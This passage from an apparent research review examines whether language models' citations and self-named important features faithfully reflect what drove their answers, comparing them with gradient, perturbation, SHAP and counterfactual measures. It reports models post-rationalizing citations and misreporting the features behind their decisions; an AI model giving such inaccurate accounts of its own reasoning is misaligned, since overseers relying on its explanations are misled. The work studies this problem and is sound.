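Coarse units have a clear advantage in a different task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four open models long documents divided into numbered chunks and had them answer questions, citing the chunks that support each statement. The chunks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences long, and the text of each document stayed the same at every chunk size.

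They scored the citations with another F1. Precision is the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant, and recall is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the cited chunks together support the statement fully, partly or not at all. Larger chunks mean more cited text, so they compared only statements with about the same number of cited sentences. Citation quality usually peaked at chunks of four to eight sentences. For statements where Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 rose from 0.37 with single-sentence chunks to 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks.

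Across models and amounts of cited text, moving from the finest chunks to the best size improved F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Wang and colleagues describe this as the loss from sentence-level citation, but the 2% and 97% figures both come from comparisons that started with two-sentence chunks, because models rarely cited that much text one sentence at a time. In the eight comparisons that started with single sentences, F1 improved by 22% to 80%. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

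In one of their examples, a statement about how a man called Alberic III was related to someone else depends on three consecutive sentences. The first names him, and the relationship comes later. When the text is split into single sentences, the model cites only the one with his name, which doesn't support the statement. If the three sentences form one chunk, citing the chunk with his name is correct because it also includes the relationship.

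The scoring favors larger chunks to some extent. A chunk counts as relevant if any part of it is, so a citation that just misses the right sentence becomes a hit once the chunk is large enough to include it. Wang and colleagues reply that recall isn't lenient in this way, and that in 15 of 16 cases it peaked before the chunks reached their largest size. This shows that very large chunks do harm, but not how much of the improvement over single sentences is real. In the range the paper examines most closely, recall for the two largest models also rose as chunks grew to eight sentences, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

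### Why support isn't influence

This doesn't show that paragraphs are also better units for naming what influenced a model, because a citation can be good even if the model never used the source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such citations corroborative and points out that they don't depend on the model. If a different model had written the same sentence, the same citation would support it equally well, but a list of influences could be right for one model and wrong for the other.

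In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore require that a cited source both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. The second condition is like the one Zhou and colleagues set. A model that already knows the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" first and then look for a document that matches.

A model's citation can also change while its answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a case in which a small Qwen model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They copied four words of its answer to the end of an unrelated plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still there. On three sets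 of questions based on Wikipedia, this kind of edit moved the citation for 9% to 15% of statements. This suggests that models sometimes choose a citation by matching words. It doesn't show that the same share of ordinary citations is wrong, since ordinary passages don't usually have pieces of the answer pasted into them.

Wang and colleagues don't test whether removing a cited chunk changes the answer, and they acknowledge that a model may have added its citations after writing the answer. Their results suggest that models find the right region of a text more easily than the exact sentence. The same might be true when a model names the features that influenced its answer, but the record-matching results show no evidence of it.

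### Choosing a unit

Since neither size is reliably more accurate, the choice depends mostly on what someone wants to do with the list.

Coarse units take far fewer runs to check. A pair of camera records has 14 fields and about 458 words, so deleting each feature once takes 15 runs for fields and about 459 for words, including the run on the full text. Even coarse units require many runs when there are many answers to check. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measure the influence of ten retrieved documents by removing one at a time, which takes 11 runs per question. They skipped this test in their full evaluation of 7,405 questions because it took too much computation. Testing every combination is usually impractical even for sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences,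 which have at least 32,768 subsets, and samples 1,000 of those subsets. Ellmer, a hybrid method from Teofili and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it mainly tests the features the model named.

The time a person spends checking citations also matters, and shorter units don't always reduce it. When Wang and colleagues annotated citations by hand, they often had to read beyond a one- or two-sentence chunk to judge a claim. With chunks of 16 sentences or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. This was their impression, and they didn't time themselves.

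Fine units are better for locating a fault, such as the one phrase in a 200-word description that made a model match two different cameras. Quoted sentences helped more with predicting the model's answer to another question in Hong and Roth's experiments, so the same person might reasonably want different units for different purposes.

Interactions between words make the choice harder. The model answers "no" for the two Nikons because "D850" and "D750" differ, and that difference is a property of the pair, not of either word alone. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a small example of how separate scores can mislead. A model computes X₁ + 2X₂X₃, each feature averages 0, and all three are 1 in the case to be explained. The output is 3 and each feature's Shapley value is 1, which makes the features look equally important. But setting X₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting X₂ or X₃ to 0 lowers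 it by 2. The paper therefore credits X₂ and X₃ jointly.

A coarse unit does this automatically if the interacting words are in the same field or sentence, but it doesn't help with the Nikons, whose model numbers are in different records. For such cases, *SPEX* (2025) searches for groups of features that act together in inputs with up to about 1,000 features. It reproduced models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores did. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the finding that when several features interact, smaller groups of them usually interact too. Someone checking a self-report by hand can use the same idea by changing the top few features in pairs as well as one at a time. Five features form ten pairs, so this takes only ten more runs.

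## Do the named features match gradient and perturbation attributions?

A researcher can compare the features a model names with a list computed from gradients or input perturbations. The computed list can't be treated as ground truth on its own, because computed attributions often conflict with one another.

### Comparing a word list with a list of scores

A model usually names a few words or phrases, while a gradient method scores every token, so researchers have to put both in the same form before comparing them. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) finds the first place each named phrase occurs, gives the tokens there a score of 1 and all other tokens a score close to 0, and computes the Pearson correlation between these scores and the gradient scores. If the model's explanation refers to the second "good"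 in a review, this method marks the first one instead.

A list of words without scores also can't perfectly match graded scores. If a model names "warm" and "funny" in "A warm and funny film", its answer becomes the scores 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The occlusion scores for this review were 0.00, 0.03, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.00. The correlation is 0.93, even though the model named exactly the two words that occlusion ranked highest.

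Top-k overlap is simpler. It is the share of the k named words that are also among the k highest-scoring words. If a text has 20 words and two lists of four words have two in common, the overlap is 50%, while random lists would average 20%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words that both lists include or both leave out, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. In the example, pₒ is 16/20 = 0.80 and pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is only 0.38. Most of the 80% agreement comes from words that neither list includes.

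If the model scores or ranks every feature, researchers can use a rank correlation, such as Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho (the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks). These work poorly when many features have the same score. Sign agreement is the share of features whose effect on the answer has the same direction in both lists, so it requires the model to state each feature's direction as well as its name.

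*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) introduces CC-SHAP, a measure that avoids converting words to scores. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions on a scale from −1 to 1. This works even for an explanation that quotes nothing from the input. But an explanation can depend on the right words without mentioning them, and a model that lists "funny" has to draw on that word to copy it, whether or not the word affected the answer.

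### ChatGPT, occlusion and LIME

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with occlusion and LIME on 100 film-review sentences. These are the results when ChatGPT answered first and explained afterwards:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Answers changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
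| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

ChatGPT did about as well as LIME on the first two measures. The measure in the last column favors occlusion because both delete one word at a time, and the gap between 7% and 14% is only seven of the 100 reviews. When ChatGPT explained first, its comprehensiveness was 0.19, against 0.15 for occlusion and 0.17 for LIME. Its top-k lists did less well. In the answer-first version, their comprehensiveness was 0.11, against 0.18 for LIME's top words, though their sufficiency was about the same.

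Despite these similar results, ChatGPT's scores disagreed strongly with those computed by occlusion and LIME, which also disagreed strongly with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may have been too weak to tell good attributions from bad ones, or that all three methods may have been mediocre in different ways.

The scores give some support to the idea that the tests were weak. Deleting a single word often left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged, so occlusion scored 54.5% of the words at 0 in the answer-first version and 82.6% in the explanation-first version. In one example, ChatGPT rated "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" at 0.90. After the researchers deleted every descriptive word, it still rated "One of the, movies" at 0.80. Because most words tied at 0, occlusion couldn't rank them, and a self-report could have matched its ranking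 closely only by luck.

### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested both the words that models named when prompted and the words that scored highest on attention or gradients. Each method chose as many words as human annotators had marked. They compared each method's words with the annotators' choices and checked how often masking those words changed the answer, but they did not measure the overlap between the methods.

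One task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The three open models tested (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) were hardly better than chance. In over 80% of cases, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered that the first sentence implied the second. Masking the whole input never changed Mistral's or Llama 2's answer, so no list of words could have looked faithful.

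Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models, which means that they trained them further on examples with correct answers. These are the shares of answers that changed afterwards:

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Highest attention | 43.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% |
| Highest gradient | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
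| Highest gradient × input | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Chosen at random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All words | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

Both gradient methods clearly beat the models' own lists on this task, and the better one also beat them for every model on the other two tasks. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that computed attributions are more faithful because they draw on the model's internal processes.

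But the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named surprisingly did worse than random words. Poor instruction-following may explain part of this. Fayyaz and colleagues note that models sometimes named the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text. They capped the number of masked words but could not add words when a model named too few, so masking the self-reported words may have removed less text than masking the random ones.

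Fine-tuning may also have damaged the explanations, since it rewarded only correct classifications. On this task, the words Llama 3 named matched the human ones less closely after fine-tuning, with F1 falling from 43 to 30. The comparison may therefore apply less to ordinary chatbots than to specialised classifiers that have partly lost the ability to follow other requests.

The results on short medical biographies partly support this suspicion. Without fine-tuning, the models already identified the person's profession in 83% to 90% of cases. At that stage, masking the words that Llama 3 named changed 37% of its answers, while masking those picked by the better gradient method changed 29%. For Mistral and Llama 2, gradients still did better, by 11 and 17 points. There were only about 100 biographies, so Llama 3's advantage amounts to about nine of them.

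### A match may come from the obvious words

Randl and colleagues directly measured agreement between self-reports and computed attributions. They tested the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3 8B. The models classified 200 food recall titles by hazard type and 200 film review excerpts as positive or negative. After each classification, the researchers sent a follow-up message asking for the most important phrases.

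For food recalls, all three models' phrases correlated positively with gradient × input. A method that combined attention with gradients agreed only with Llama 3's phrases. For film reviews, none of the models' phrases correlated with any of the computed attributions.

Randl and colleagues argue that the agreement on food recalls was indirect. A recall title is short and usually contains one or two words that determine the answer, such as "salmonella". A gradient method is likely to find that word because the model uses it, and the model is likely to name it because it is an obvious choice. The two could then agree even if the model had no information about its own processing. In film reviews, the evidence is more spread out, and the agreement disappears.

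This is plausible, but two tasks can't establish it, particularly since the models classified the recalls poorly. A partial correlation would be a more direct test. Suppose that the self-reports and the gradient scores both have a correlation of 0.6 with the words that people marked (the numbers are invented). If this is the only connection between them, their correlation with each other should be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The partial correlation measures what remains after removing this indirect part:

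r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃)/√[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here 1 is the self-report, 2 the gradient scores and 3 the human choices. If r₁₂ is 0.36, the result is 0. If r₁₂ is 0.50, the result is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22, which would suggest that the self-report matched the gradients in a way the human choices didn't explain.

A later paper by the same team, *Mind the Gap* (2025), extends the work to models with up to 70 billion parameters and a third task. It describes models' choice of phrases as a "guess" based on their training data. Good guesses may be harder to distinguish from real self-knowledge in larger models. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models' edits changed the answer more often and fell more often on the evidence that people had marked.

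### When a computed attribution picks a formatting marker

The latest version of Brandl and Eberle's *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) covers newer models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models judged film reviews and looked for signs of forced labour in news articles. When a model answered correctly, Brandl and Eberle asked it to name the relevant words. They then compared those words with human choices and with attributions from gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation.

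The models agreed fairly well with people on English film reviews, where kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For news articles, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on which sign of forced labour the model had to detect.

The computed attributions looked quite different from the models' lists. Relevance propagation often gave its highest scores to the special marker that opens every prompt and also favored "Reuters", "CNN" and people's names, while the models named words like "trafficking" and "conditions". Common function words made up 35% to 38% of the most influential tokens in the models' lists but only 12% to 25% in the computed attributions.

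Not all of these mismatches should count against the self-report. The opening marker may matter a great deal to the model's internal processing, but it is the same for every article, so it can't explain why the model answered "yes" to one and "no" to another. It makes sense to leave it out before comparing the lists, and MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, lets users exclude punctuation and prompt templates in this way. "Reuters", however, appears in only some articles. A model could have learned to rely on it, just as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", and then the mismatch would reveal a fault in the self-report.

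Brandl and Eberle also removed words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Removing the words the models named produced the steepest early drop, which seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues. However, the models hadn't ranked their words, so Brandl and Eberle tried out removals and put the most damaging ones first, while the words from relevance propagation were removed in order of their scores. When they removed the models' words in random order, the early drop was less pronounced.

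This shows that the models' lists contained influential words, but not that the models could identify which words those were, or that their lists were better than the computed ones. The comparison with human choices is fairer, because Brandl and Eberle ranked both sets of words in the same way. Overall, the models' words were at least as influential as the human ones.

### Ranking the sources of a summary

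Gradient methods need access to a model's weights and code. For this reason, Randl and colleagues tested no models larger than eight billion parameters, and Fayyaz and colleagues could ask GPT-4 Turbo to name words but could not compute attributions for it. For closed models, researchers have to change the input instead and track the model's probabilities or, if those are unavailable, its stated confidence or the similarity of its outputs.

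Monteiro Paes and colleagues used both probabilities and similarity when they compared MExGen with self-reports on news summaries. They numbered the parts of each article and asked the model that had written the summary to rank the parts by importance. This made the task easier, because the model only had to list numbers. They then removed the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. The scores are areas under the resulting curve, so higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

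| Articles | Model | Measure of change | MExGen | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 8B | Probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 8B | Similarity | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | Similarity | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 8B | Probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 8B | Similarity | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
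| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | Similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The MExGen column shows its LIME-like version, though MExGen can also use leave-one-out. The self-reports never beat either method, although those from DeepSeek-V3, by far the larger model, tied with leave-one-out on CNN/Daily Mail. Computed attributions also beat self-reports in Teofili and colleagues' record-matching tests, which used newer models.

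The size of MExGen's advantage depends heavily on the measure. On XSUM, Granite's own ranking scored half as much as MExGen's by probability but four-fifths as much by similarity. In every row, MExGen chose its top parts with the same measure that later graded them, while the model had no access to that measure. It would be fairer to choose with one measure and grade with another. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, another computed method, in this way, MExGen could still score higher, so the shared measure probably doesn't fully explain its advantage.

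News articles also tend to put the main facts first, so a model could do fairly well on these articles by always ranking the opening sentence first. A ranking that follows this rule would be a useful baseline.

### Directions of influence in financial records

Two papers from 2025 compare self-reports with SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, on financial records. In AlMarri, Marti and colleagues' *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, three open models with seven to nine billion parameters estimated how likely borrowers were to repay their loans. The researchers compared the direction of influence each model stated with the direction SHAP gave for two features, the debt-to-income ratio and the lender's credit grade. The directions mostly matched. The exception was Gemma 2, which described a high debt ratio as bad for repayment even though its SHAP values suggested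 that very high ratios raised its estimate. Anyone who knows a little about lending could have given the same directions, so the matches are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested many more features. Four models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. The researchers correlated each feature's values with its SHAP values across 250 records to find the direction of its influence. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

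When the prompt also asked for a brief reason, Gemma 2 9B matched SHAP on 27 of the 47 features across the three tasks, Llama 3.2 3B on 21, Mistral 7B on 16 and Qwen2.5 7B on 14. Random guesses would match about 16. Gemma did clearly better than chance, while Mistral and Qwen showed no evidence of reporting accurately how the features affected their predictions. Asking for a reason raised each model's average score but sometimes lowered its score on a particular task.

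These were probably not self-reports. The prompt gave the model the name of one feature and asked what impact it would have "on the classification task". The model saw neither a record nor its own answer, so it was being asked about bankruptcy rather than its own predictions. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the associations of words such as "cash" and "profit", and they suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. That would be a good test of whether the names influence the predictions, but it would leave a model with little basis for answering a question about a feature it can't see in use.

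The word "positive" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either favorable or pointing toward the positive class. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is going bankrupt, so a feature that protects a company should be labeled "negative", but a model might call it "positive" because it is good for the company. In the loan task, the positive class is full repayment, so the two meanings agree. Across the four models, agreement was 52% for loans, 36% for bankruptcies and 40% for expired licences, where the positive class is again the bad outcome. The tasks differ in other ways, but we would expect lower agreement on bankruptcies and licences if some models had misread the question.

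The SHAP values were themselves estimates. For a loan record with 21 features, AlMarri and colleagues used four random orders of the features and five typical records to fill in missing values. This took about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model runs per record, or 110,000 for 250 records. A more common SHAP method would have needed about five times as many. A single direction also can't describe a feature like debt ratio in Gemma, which may lower the model's estimate over part of its range and raise it elsewhere.

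### How much should a mismatch count?

A mismatch is easier to judge when we know how well computed attributions agree with each other on the same inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran the same version of MExGen on the same summarization model and varied only the measure of how much the output changed. The scores based on probabilities had Spearman correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on five measures that compare texts. A self-report that correlated at 0.5 with the probability-based scores would therefore match them about as well as MExGen's other scores did, even though 0.5 looks poor on its own.

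Researchers should therefore report at least three correlations: the self-report with each of two computed methods, and the two methods with each other. If the methods correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.1 with the self-report, the self-report is probably wrong. If all three correlations are around 0.3, there is no particular reason to single out the self-report as wrong.

Close agreement between two computed methods is better evidence if they work differently. Occlusion and LIME both delete words, so both could be wrong if the model reacts oddly to broken sentences. A gradient method deletes nothing, so its agreement with occlusion would be harder to explain as a shared mistake.

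## Do the named features match what changes the model's decision?

Computed attributions can be wrong, so agreement with one doesn't prove that a model has named the right features. Researchers can also compare the named features with how the model's decision changes when they change the input. Three papers from 2026 do this in different ways, and all three find that self-reports are clearly better than guesses but often wrong about a particular decision.

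### Three features behind each decision

Pawar and colleagues ran their advisor task on 100 clients, each with 18 fields, and their prompt-risk task on 100 chatbot prompts. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity, requests for illegal advice and jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules). The models named their top three features for each decision, and the researchers measured the necessity and sufficiency of the named and unnamed features.

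They then calculated Spearman's rho between the order of the three named features and the order of their scores. For three features without ties, rho is 1 − Σd²/4, where d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two orders. These are the averages:

| Task | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 0.349 | 0.354 |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 0.431 | 0.580 |

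With only three features, rho can take four values: 1 if the two orders are the same, 0.5 if two neighbours have swapped places, −0.5 if one feature has moved from one end to the other while the other two keep their order, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.35 could mean that, out of 100 lists, 42 were in the right order, 28 scored 0.5, 18 scored −0.5 and 12 were reversed. Random orders would give about 17, 33, 33 and 17. The models' order carries some information, but a reader shouldn't put much weight on which feature comes first in a particular reply.

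The averages cover eight settings: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 makes up half of each average. Counting it once would lower the advisor correlation with sufficiency from 0.35 to 0.30 and hardly change the other three. The correlations vary much more between models. On risky prompts, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini and 0.014 for Haiku, whose order was no better than random.

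### How often does a model leave out a stronger feature?

A list can be in the right order and still omit the feature that mattered most. Pawar and colleagues counted an omission whenever at least one unnamed feature scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones. When features were scored by necessity, this happened in 57.6% of advisor replies and 25.8% of risk replies. When they were scored by sufficiency, it happened in 58.1% of advisor replies and 8.9% of risk replies.

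The advisor figures look bad, but the comparison is hard to pass because it sets the highest score among 15 unnamed fields against the lowest among three named ones. Each score comes from only three runs, so at least one of the 15 unnamed fields is likely to score high by luck.

A hypothetical case shows how much chance could matter. Suppose the model always names the three strongest fields, and changing any one of them changes the recommendation 60% of the time, while changing any of the other 15 does so 20% of the time. If the three runs for each field are independent, an unnamed field will outscore the weakest named one in about 65% of replies, and the highest unnamed score will average 0.64. These assumptions are fairly realistic, because the named fields had an average necessity score of about 0.6, and in a small pilot where GPT-5.4 ranked every field, the fourth-ranked field averaged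 0.21. In the actual results, 57.6% of replies had such an omission, and the highest unnamed score averaged 0.698.

Some of the omissions may still have been real. Pawar and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so repeated runs probably agreed more often than independent ones would. If they always agreed, the omissions would be real, at least for the replacement values the researchers tried. Ties also lower the figure, because an unnamed field counts only if it scores strictly higher. The models also did far better than chance, since three fields picked at random would be the strongest three in only one of 816 cases.

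A better test would use one set of runs to pick the strongest unnamed field and the weakest named one, then compare them on new runs. Without new runs, another of the paper's findings is also hard to interpret. The three named fields had an average necessity score of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed fields. But the researchers picked the unnamed fields for their high scores, so luck probably inflated their average.

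The lower omission rates for risky prompts are weak evidence that the models explained those decisions better. A model that names three risks can't omit any if the prompt contains only three, and can omit only one if it contains four. If half of the prompts had three risks and the models always named them all, the overall omission rate of 25.8% would correspond to about 52% of the prompts in which an omission was possible.

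### Knowing what usually matters

The models were much better at naming the fields that matter in general. Pawar and colleagues counted how often each of the 18 client fields appeared in a top three and correlated this with the field's average scores. The correlation was 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked high on both counts.

A model could achieve this without any information about a particular decision. If it listed financial goals, age and assets for every client, its lists would match the averages well but would be wrong for a client whose recommendation depended on a preference for video calls. This may be why the correlation is so high across fields but only about 0.35 within individual replies, although noise also affects the second figure more.

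For risky prompts, the correlations across the eight categories were lower, at 0.690 and 0.500. The models named jailbreak attempts in a larger share of the prompts that contained them than they did for any other category. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may name the category that seems most serious instead of the one that most affected the rating. Someone who used these explanations to decide which risks to work on might spend too much time on jailbreaks.

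Different models also tended to name the same features. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.676 for advisors and 0.729 for risky prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models may have decided in similar ways, or their lists may reflect a common idea of what ought to matter in choosing an advisor.

### Does more reasoning help?

GPT-5.4 left out fewer strong features when it reasoned for longer. This table counts omissions by sufficiency:

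| Reasoning effort | Omissions, advisors | Omissions, risky prompts | Correlation with necessity, advisors | Correlation with sufficiency, advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With 100 clients, the drop from 76% to 40% is too large to be due to chance. The order of the named features improved between no reasoning and low effort, but not consistently after that. More reasoning may have helped the model pick features. It may also have made the recommendations steadier. That would reduce noise in the scores and produce fewer omissions even if the lists were no better.

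Picking the right features and ordering them are partly separate skills. On the advisor task, Opus 4.6 omitted a stronger field less often than Sonnet 5 (51% against 64%, measured by necessity), but Sonnet 5 was better at ordering the fields it named.

### Working out the reason from past choices

If a model has made thousands of similar choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature usually counts and use this to work out what probably drove a new choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did this with pairs of drugs, policies and software products. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on every attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to pick an option and name the single most important attribute, in a reply as short as "A. Safety."

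They fitted this formula to each model's choices on 400 problems per theme, shown in several versions:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model picks option A, and each d is A's level on an attribute minus B's, with low, medium and high counted as −1, 0 and 1. Each β is that attribute's weight, estimated from the choices. Multiplying β by d gives the attribute's contribution to a particular choice. The "driver" is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted option.

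Take two drugs (the levels and weights are invented, and β₀ is 0):

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | d | β | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | medium | high | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Safety | high | low | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Durability | medium | medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adherence | low | medium | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, so the formula gives A a probability of 0.55. The driver is safety. Efficacy has the largest weight overall, but here it counts against A. A model that named efficacy as its reason for choosing A would be reporting what usually matters most to it rather than what favored A.

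The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted every attribute equally, so the estimated weights do capture something about each model. The attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models' choices have a clear structure that the models can only partly report. The evidence supports this, but comparing the formula's 80.4% accuracy on choices with the 61.0% match rate on attributes exaggerates the gap. Guessing would get half of the choices right but only about a quarter of the attributes. The match rate also includes cases in which the formula predicted the wrong option. For example, if the model picked drug B and sensibly named efficacy, but the formula predicted A because of safety, this would count as a mismatch. If models never name an attribute that favors the option they rejected,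 all the matches come from the 80.4% of choices that the formula got right, and the match rate among those is 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

Some of the remaining mismatches occur when two attributes contribute almost equally. In another analysis, Freedman and Toni worked out the driver from the option the model picked, then sorted the choices by how far the largest contribution exceeded the second-largest. The model named something other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps.

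Results were worse with more attributes. In a test with hospital cybersecurity plans, each with six attributes, the driver again came from the model's actual choice. GPT-5-mini named the driver 64.4% of the time and Qwen3-14B 56.0%, although the formula predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of their choices, respectively.

To check whether the models were naming attributes at random, the researchers replaced durability with an attribute that should have no bearing on which drug is better. The models named "packaging symmetry" in 0.3% of cases and "label border thickness" in 0.2%. This rules out random naming, but the test is easy to pass, because a model that named whatever sounded plausible would also avoid these attributes.

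In a harder comparison, the same model read the same two options in a new conversation and scored how decisive each attribute was, without choosing an option. Its highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute it named when it chose, so having just made the choice gave the models no visible advantage.

Each model ran with and without thinking, meaning extra reasoning before the reply. These are averages over the three themes:

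| Model | Choices predicted, no thinking | Choices predicted, thinking | Attribute matched, no thinking | Attribute matched, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

Thinking improved the match by about 9 to 16 points for three of the models, even though their choices became slightly harder to predict. For Ministral, both figures fell by about 12 points. Its thinking version is a separately trained model, so thinking may not have caused the drop. The formula also predicted far fewer of that version's choices, so the driver it identifies is a poor standard for judging the explanations.

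### Is the driver the real reason?

The driver is estimated from how a model usually chooses, so it can't capture exceptions. If a model picked one drug because of its durability, the formula would still give durability its usual small weight. The formula also adds up the features' contributions, so it wouldn't fit a model that ignored efficacy whenever safety was low.

Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible formulas, one of which also allowed for combinations of attributes. Across the three themes, the formulas gave the same driver 93% to 96% of the time, so the choice of formula explains only a small part of the mismatch with the self-reports.

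Better evidence comes from changing the attributes. In three of the settings, all without thinking, the researchers found 314 cases in which the model named one attribute and the formula credited another. They then removed each attribute in turn, or set it to medium for both options:

| Change | Choice changed after altering the driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
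| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the self-report and the formula disagreed, the formula was usually better at predicting what would change the choice. But altering the named attribute still changed about a third of the choices, so many of these self-reports named an attribute that mattered, though not the most important one. Altering the driver left the choice unchanged in about 40% of the cases, which is a good reason not to treat the driver as the ground truth.

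A formula fitted to a model's choices reveals even less about why a feature has its weight. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with medical diagnoses. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever the expected harm of missing it is at least as great as the expected harm of a false alarm. If it diagnoses a patient whom it gives a 20% chance of being ill, it must treat a missed illness as at least four times as harmful as a false alarm (0.8/0.2). If it thinks the chance is 50%, it could treat the two errors as equally harmful. The diagnosis alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the researchers also asked each model for its probabilities before estimating how it weighed the two errors. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, had trouble describing the relative harms that best explained their decisions.

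Freedman and Toni's weights have a similar ambiguity. Efficacy could have a large weight because the model gives efficacy high priority, or because it treats the step from medium to high efficacy as large. This matters more for claims about what a model values than for attribution, because efficacy affects the choice either way.

### Can an observer use the explanation?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches the most favorable conclusion of the three. Its test, counterfactual simulation, is easier to pass because an explanation can help an observer predict the model's next answer without naming the strongest feature.

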